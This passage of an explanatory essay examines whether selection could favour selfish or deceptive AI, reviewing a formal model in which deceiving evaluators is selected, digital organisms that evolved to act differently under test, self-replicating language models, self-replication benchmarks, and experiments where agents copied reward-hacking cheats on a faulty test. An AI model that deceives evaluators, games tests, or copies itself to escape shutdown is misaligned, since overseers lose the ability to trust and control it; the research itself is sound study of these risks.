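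Designers can prevent copying errors from being passed on. Yudkowsky mentions a Foresight Institute proposal to encrypt a nanodevice's instructions so that changing a single bit scrambles all of them. A damaged copy then fails instead of becoming a new variant. Developers could protect a model's weights from accidental changes in much the same way, but this wouldn't stop an AI with permission to rewrite its successor from making deliberate changes.

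### One-step selection

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay accepted that his conditions might be necessary for building complex structures, but pointed out that selection can do great damage without building any. For example, self-copying nanobots might have a circuit that shuts off replication after a while. If a mutation breaks the circuit in one of them, its descendants keep multiplying when the others stop, so one round of selection is enough to make the population uncontrolled. The commenter also mentioned Hanson's colonizers, who might gain little complexity through evolution, although a type that was very rare at the start would still come to dominate the frontier.

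This is a good reply, especially for AI. Bacteria need cumulative selection because nobody designs them, but an AI model is already complex when it is released. If someone releases a version that can write code, find computers and copy itself without a limit, those abilities don't have to evolve. Selection only has to make that version more common than the rest. The 1% variant in the example above took over in the same way, and nothing new appeared in the 100 generations.

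Yudkowsky's conditions are therefore a reason to doubt that cunning new AIs will evolve gradually, at least for now, but a much weaker reason to doubt that an existing dangerous variant would spread.

### Breeders and dogs

A variant's success also depends on who selects it. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI systems can satisfy Lewontin's conditions but regard those conditions as a bare minimum. In standard cases of natural selection, small blind changes pass from parents to offspring. AI developers borrow ideas from rivals, make large changes at once, and choose the changes they expect to work. Boudry and Friederich argue that the more foresight guides the process, the less it resembles evolution in the wild.

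They think domestication is a better comparison. Human Progress defines it by control over reproduction, so house cats are only partly domesticated, since most roam freely. Dog breeders have selected strongly against aggression towards people, and a dog that attacks a person may be killed or kept from breeding. A gene for docility is still "selfish" in Dawkins's sense, even though it makes dogs friendly. Similarly, strong competition among AI companies could favour obedient AIs if customers and regulators want obedience.

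The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels drew a similar distinction in an April 2026 paper. Its abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, separates "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without such control. The three researchers worry that breeder scenarios could turn into ecosystem scenarios. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and different users will select for different things, including the ability to evade filters.

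In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), Boudry replies that dogs also had thousands of breeders with different tastes, and that this variety makes a single selfish type less likely to emerge everywhere. He adds that if criminals breed AIs for attacks, the harm comes from human intentions, not blind evolution. He is right about the cause, but deliberate breeding doesn't make such an AI less dangerous.

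Müller and his colleagues also object that farmers mostly select for traits that don't affect whether they can control the animal, such as fur colour or the taste of milk, while AI developers select for intelligence, which could affect control. Boudry answers with the example of chess computers, which have improved for decades without becoming harder to control. This shows that skill alone need not bring a wish to dominate. But chess programs can only choose moves on a board, so they are weak evidence about systems that can write software and act on the internet.

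Both sides agree that AIs reproducing outside human control would be dangerous. An imperfect attempt to eliminate them would favour the ones best at escaping it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but he expects any that escape to end up in a long contest with security experts, as computer viruses have. Müller and his colleagues want stricter precautions. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they recommend that central human control over AI reproduction be "absolute and complete".

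*Reply to Boudry* (2026) also denies that breeding is safe. It argues that developers will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and that such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders worked for millennia without knowing any genetics. He adds that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving people, because its spread doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds.

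### A model of evolution under human control

That last claim needs a model of what happens when people choose which AIs spread. The economist Tyler Cowen had already asked Hendrycks for something similar in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023). He wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models, and he couldn't see why Hendrycks reached such extreme conclusions without one.

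Kenneth Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, supplies one. Each program in his model designs its own successors, and people decide how much computing power those successors get. This allocation is the program's fitness, f. Designs never return to an earlier form, so the possible histories make up an endlessly branching tree. If y_m(t) is the amount of program m running in generation t, and Q_nm is the probability that m designs program n as its successor, then

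y_n(t+1) = Σ_m Q_nm f_m y_m(t)

The amount of a program in the next generation is the sum of what all its possible parents contribute, and each parent contributes in proportion to its fitness.

People control how much computing power each program gets (f) but not which successors it designs (Q), so fitness need not rise. Suppose every program can design only one successor, and each successor is worse than the last. People can reduce the computing power they hand out, but they have no better program to give it to, and fitness can fall to zero. A program's long-run success depends on how well all its descendants do, and a program that scores well today may be bad at designing others.

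Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable level if two conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and at least a fixed fraction η of every program's offspring must be "locked" copies, which have the same fitness as the original and only ever produce copies of themselves. The locked copies preserve each good design while other descendants try new ones, and the fittest locked copies eventually outgrow everything else. If those offspring only had to match their parent's fitness, without being locked, average fitness could fluctuate forever.

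To study deception, Harris splits fitness into two parts:

f = f_C + f_D

Here f_C is what a program gains from real capability and f_D is what it gains from deceiving its evaluators. He assumes that the two evolve independently. Under the same two conditions, selection then pushes both to their highest reachable values.

Suppose, for example, that two locked programs each have a capability worth 1, and one gains another 0.1 by misleading its evaluators. It multiplies 10% faster than the honest program, so it goes from 1% of the population to over 99% in 100 generations, as in the earlier calculation, except that this time people made every choice. The deceptive program would outcompete the honest one even if its capability were 0.95, since its total would be 1.05. The evaluators would then end up with worse AIs than they started with.

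This is a strong answer to Boudry's claim that deception doesn't help a model spread. But Boudry also argues that deception is a disadvantage because AI companies retrain models when they find them deceiving people. In Harris's terms, f_D would be negative for any deception that evaluators notice. But it would still be positive for deception they miss, and the penalty would favour the deception that is hardest to detect.

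Harris suggests allocating computing power according to performance on well-defined tasks instead of human judgment. Programs might still exploit flaws in the tasks, but they would gain nothing by fooling people. Even then, a population made up almost entirely of good programs might have a terrible expected outcome if a single badly misaligned one could cause a catastrophe.

Harris acknowledges that the model leaves out a lot. Its AIs don't communicate, can't respond to how people behave, and can't combine code from different lineages, though Boudry and Friederich think borrowing across lineages is one of the things that sets AI development apart. Capability and deception also seem unlikely to be independent, because a more capable system should be better at deceiving. The result concerns only deception that earns a reward, and it doesn't establish Hendrycks's broader conclusion that the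 most influential AIs will be selfish. But it does show that human control over reproduction is not enough to rule out harmful traits.

### Selection and instrumental convergence

Most writers who expect AIs to protect themselves rely on a different argument, instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set it out in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running and has plenty of resources, so a system that plans well will tend to seek both. Boudry quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead," in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026).

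Selection requires variation and repeated generations, but no planning. Bacteria, for example, evolve resistance to antibiotics without understanding them. Instrumental convergence requires a system that can plan, but it can occur in a single system with no ancestors or descendants.

The two arguments therefore call for different precautions. If every copy of an AI is exact, selection cannot favor some copies over others, but each copy may still be a planner that resists being switched off. An AI with no lasting goals has no reason to resist, but if such AIs copied themselves with variations, the versions that were hardest to remove would become more common.

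Boudry finds selection a more convincing route to selfish AI than instrumental convergence, because evolution has certainly produced selfish creatures, whereas instrumental convergence depends on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected. But those creatures took a very long time to evolve, and an AI that plans could behave selfishly without evolving. It could also start an evolutionary process if it made modified copies of itself to avoid shutdown. Similarly, Müller and colleagues say that evolution did not cause models to copy themselves in experiments, but that such copying could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

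In May 2026, Dawkins published an essay in *UnHerd* about consciousness and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which is a separate matter from what copying would select for. In an interview that August, he said that self-preservation could emerge as a goal in AI. Such a goal might arise through selection or through planning, but only selection would make it an example of what he described in *The Selfish Gene*.

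## What has been observed in self-copying programs and language models

In the late 1940s, a few years before biologists knew the structure of DNA, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce. A machine that builds its own offspring needs a description to build from, and the offspring needs one too if it is to reproduce. But a description that contained a complete description of itself would never end. Von Neumann solved this by using one description twice. The machine follows it as instructions to build the offspring, then copies it without interpreting it and puts the copy inside the offspring. Cells use DNA in both ways, making proteins from it and copying it before they divide. An error in the copying changes what the next machine builds, and later machines inherit the error, so machines like this could evolve.

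### Tierra and its parasites

Computer viruses copy themselves but don't evolve on their own. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the biologist Thomas Ray attributed this to the brittleness of ordinary machine code, in which almost any random change produces a program that doesn't work. He designed Tierra, a simulated computer whose language of only 32 instructions was meant to tolerate mutation better. The simulation was also a safety measure, because programs written for it can't spread to real computers.

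Ray put a single hand-written program into Tierra. It was 80 instructions long and only copied itself. Its descendants inherited its instructions, and the system introduced variation by flipping bits at random in memory and during copying. The programs competed for memory and processor time, and those that copied themselves faster became more common without anyone scoring them.

Parasites soon appeared in Tierra. In one case, a single flipped bit turned a marker halfway through the program into the marker for the program's end. The mutant therefore measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those, which left out the copying code. Its offspring couldn't reproduce alone, but Tierra let programs run code in a neighbour's memory, so they used their neighbours' copying code. Ray (1996), in *parasites*, reports that such programs replicated almost twice as fast as their hosts, because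 they had only about half as much to copy. Hosts that resisted parasites evolved later, as did programs that exploited the parasites. The first step was small, though, because the parasite arose by losing copying code that Ray had already written.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and colleagues, describes how Charles Ofria tried to stop his digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. He tested each mutant separately and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. The test's inputs never changed, and the organisms evolved to respond to them by not replicating. When he randomized the inputs, the organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, so some fast replicators still passed the test.

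### Replication from random bytes

Ray began with a program that could already copy itself. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) began instead with 524,288 programs of 32 random bytes each. In every round, their software changes one byte in about one in 64 programs, then tests whether each program can calculate a particular polynomial. A program that passes has a 70 to 100% chance of interacting with another, depending on how quickly it finished, compared with 30% for a program that fails. For an interaction, the software joins two programs end to end, runs them as one and splits the result back into two halves. The software itself never copies a program, so a program spreads only if running it writes its own bytes over its partner's.

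Self-copying programs emerged reliably. The first kind to dominate used all 32 bytes for copying, in a long chain of instructions that moved two bytes at a time. As it spread, the number of solved tasks fell, because these programs had no room left for arithmetic. A second kind, built around an instruction that copies a whole block of memory, needed only a few bytes and eventually took over. It took over even without the tasks, since mutations broke it less often, but the tasks made the change much faster, although they rewarded only arithmetic. When the researchers removed the block-copy instruction, programs evolved a loop that copied one byte at a time.

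In a minority of runs, programs evolved to behave differently in the test than in interactions. One of the processor's storage slots usually held a non-zero number in the test and always held zero in an interaction. Some programs used this difference to stop early in the test, which saved running time, and to keep copying in interactions. Random mutation and a small penalty for slowness were enough to produce this behavior, without planning by any program.

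The experiment is weaker evidence that self-copying is a good way to develop ability. In a control version, the software copied the programs exactly, and the programs could use all 32 bytes for arithmetic. They solved more of the hard tasks than the self-copying programs did.

The first replicator can also appear without selection. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) studied a related soup of 64-byte programs. They tested about 5 million programs on average before finding one that copied itself, but only 450,000 when they drew programs at random with working instructions making up about half of the bytes. A replicator found this way is still a single program, and it needs to interact with others to take over the population.

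### Language models that train their offspring

Arend Hintze, who studies artificial life at Dalarna University in Sweden, argues in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) that a language model replicates but cannot evolve when it copies its own weight file, because exact copies do not vary. Hintze therefore looked for ways a model could reproduce with errors that its descendants inherit.

The main one follows von Neumann closely. The genome is a 1,791-byte computer program written by Claude Opus 5.5. When the program runs, it builds a small neural network and trains it only on the program's own text until the network has memorized it. Hintze's software then prompts the network with "Let there be life!" and the network writes out the program, which becomes the next genome. Mutations arise because the software draws each character at random from the probabilities the network assigns, so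 an unlikely character sometimes gets in. The software runs every genome by the same rules and never edits one.

Hintze followed one line for three generations and took 20 offspring genomes from each parent. The number of exact copies was 14 in the first generation, 15 in the second and 14 in the third. The other 17 genomes all contained errors that broke the program, such as saving the new network under a misspelled name. To find out whether harmless errors are inherited, Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the computer ignores. In one offspring the word "ever" became "evs.", and all 20 of its offspring had the same misspelling, as did all 20 offspring of one of those.

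Selection improved copying accuracy in an experiment by Hintze, who built a deliberately poor replicator, only about 5.5% of whose offspring were exact copies, and let 100 of them compete. Each had the same amount of computation and used whatever was left after its own training to produce offspring. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies. Two mutations account for the rise, one that made the network wider and one that made it learn faster. The original could produce 24 offspring, of which two were exact copies, while an early carrier of both mutations could produce 25, of which 21 were exact. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from fidelity rather than fecundity.

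An earlier version of Hintze's experiment chose parents by how quickly they trained, so a mutant that barely trained its network took 99 of the 100 places in one generation. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

The parts of a genome that were not under selection slowly decayed. One lineage carried 100 facts as questions and answers, and 26 of them had mutated after 300 steps. Another carried a table of rules for catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. Hintze selected for success at this task and designed the training so that mutations occurred mostly in the table. The lineage's score rose from about chance to perfect in 107 steps.

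### Selection against mutation

Hintze also tried using the network's weights as the genome. The network writes a program that copies its weights with small random changes. At the highest of four mutation rates, most of the 100 populations died out because harmful changes built up faster than selection removed them. Twelve survived because they stopped mutating. In each of them, the line of code that altered the weights had turned into a comment, so the program skipped it. A parent that copies itself exactly has no broken offspring, so this variant took over and evolution stopped. When Hintze gave exact copies a fitness of zero, all 80 further populations went extinct.

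Software can copy itself without errors, while organisms can't, even though they face the same pressure towards accurate copying. Error-free copying makes runaway evolution less likely in models that copy their own weights.

### What it would cost a large model

Some current language models can write a working genome. Hintze gave nine flagship models a description of the task and up to five attempts each, and five wrote a genome whose offspring also reproduced. Two of seven mid-sized open models succeeded too, but none of the eighteen mostly smaller models that Hintze ran locally did. However, the networks these genomes produce contain almost no information beyond their own genome.

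A model with general knowledge can't write all of it into a genome, so its offspring has to learn from samples of the parent's output. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pre-trained language models. After learning from 2 billion tokens (word fragments), the child could copy the genome almost exactly, but on benchmarks it recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. Training took about two days on a data-centre chip. Training a population of 100 children on five times as much text would take four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. Hintze expects each further generation to lose more knowledge. The smallest model that managed to write a genome is 45 times larger than Qwen3-0.6B.

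People routinely avoid the cost of training a child model from scratch by copying a model's weights and then fine-tuning the copy, which cheaply reintroduces variation. Hintze discusses, but did not test, a model that would fine-tune its own copies on training text that it also passes on and varies. Hintze would call this process Lamarckian rather than Darwinian, since offspring would inherit what their parents had learned. The distinction matters for Hintze's question of whether language models meet a Darwinian definition of life, but it matters less for predicting what will spread, because the Price equation holds however the variation arose.

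### Tests of self-replication

Several groups have tested whether models can set up a working copy of a model on another computer. On the 2025 benchmark RepliBench, models could complete many of the separate steps but could not reliably complete the whole process. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), models completed the whole process in a test environment. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes self-replication among the risks it assesses in new models, and adds a scenario in which the model faces repeated threats of termination.

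These tests measure the ability to copy, not selection. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes an experiment in which the models were told to make the copies and the weights didn't vary. The Claude and GPT models in that evaluation copied the weights of an open model, Qwen3.5, instead of their own, much as a cell copies a virus. If one of them had a quirk that made it better at copying, the copies would not inherit the quirk, so selection could not make it more common. An open model that copies its own weights passes on whatever made it good at copying, and selection could favour it over models that copy themselves less well.

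### Cheating that spreads between agents

Behaviour can spread between models without anyone copying weights. Susan Blackmore has argued since 2008 that information that machines copy, vary and select without human help is a third replicator, after genes and memes. She called its units "temes", short for technological memes. At the time, machines copied enormous amounts of information, but people did most of the varying and selecting. AI agents that read and rewrite each other's work are a better test of her idea than those machines were.

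In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School ran 17 experiments of this kind with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The rules forbade writing code specially to pass the tests, but agents could report the fault. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 such cases.

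Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. This time no code was marked as accepted. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of that gap may exist because some problems are easier to cheat on, and agents working on those would both cheat more and have more cheating neighbours. But almost no agents cheated in teams of the same size that could not see earlier work, so the planted cheater probably started the spread.

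Whether this counts as replication depends on what passes from one agent to the next. In a 2000 critique of the idea of memes, the anthropologist Dan Sperber pointed out that laughter is contagious, although nobody learns how to laugh from the person whose laughter triggered theirs. In his view, a copy must get its relevant features from the original, and it isn't enough for the original to trigger something already there.

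Much of the cheating looks like laughter by this standard, because the agents already knew how to cheat. In the experiment where Vaid checked whether cheating agents had copied their code, every one had written its own. When lone agents with no cheat in view were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that saw an empty record and were not told this. They seem to have taken the statement as permission. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, but the effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

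Permission can't explain all of the cheating, because an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. Those agents may have learned a method from what they saw, but that alone wouldn't make the cheat a replicator. Differences between cheats would also have to persist from agent to agent, so that versions more likely to be copied could become more common. Until someone shows this, "imitation" describes the results well enough.

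Researchers have found this sort of inheritance in text. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) passed messages promoting some belief, such as the importance of protecting whales, along chains of up to ten agents. Each agent talked to the next, then lost all memory of the conversation except what it had saved in files. Many messages kept spreading while their content changed. One that began as a call for AI rights lost its position on rights but kept the request to treat the next mind as real and ask it to do the same.

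The researchers had bred these messages, using a language model to write variants and software to keep those that spread best with their content intact. Some of the successful ones told each agent to pass the text on word for word, so the agent both follows the text and copies it, as in von Neumann's arrangement. These messages pass Sperber's test and come close to Blackmore's temes, although people chose what to select for. Most worked on only some models, harmful messages spread less well than harmless ones, and a short warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all the messages.
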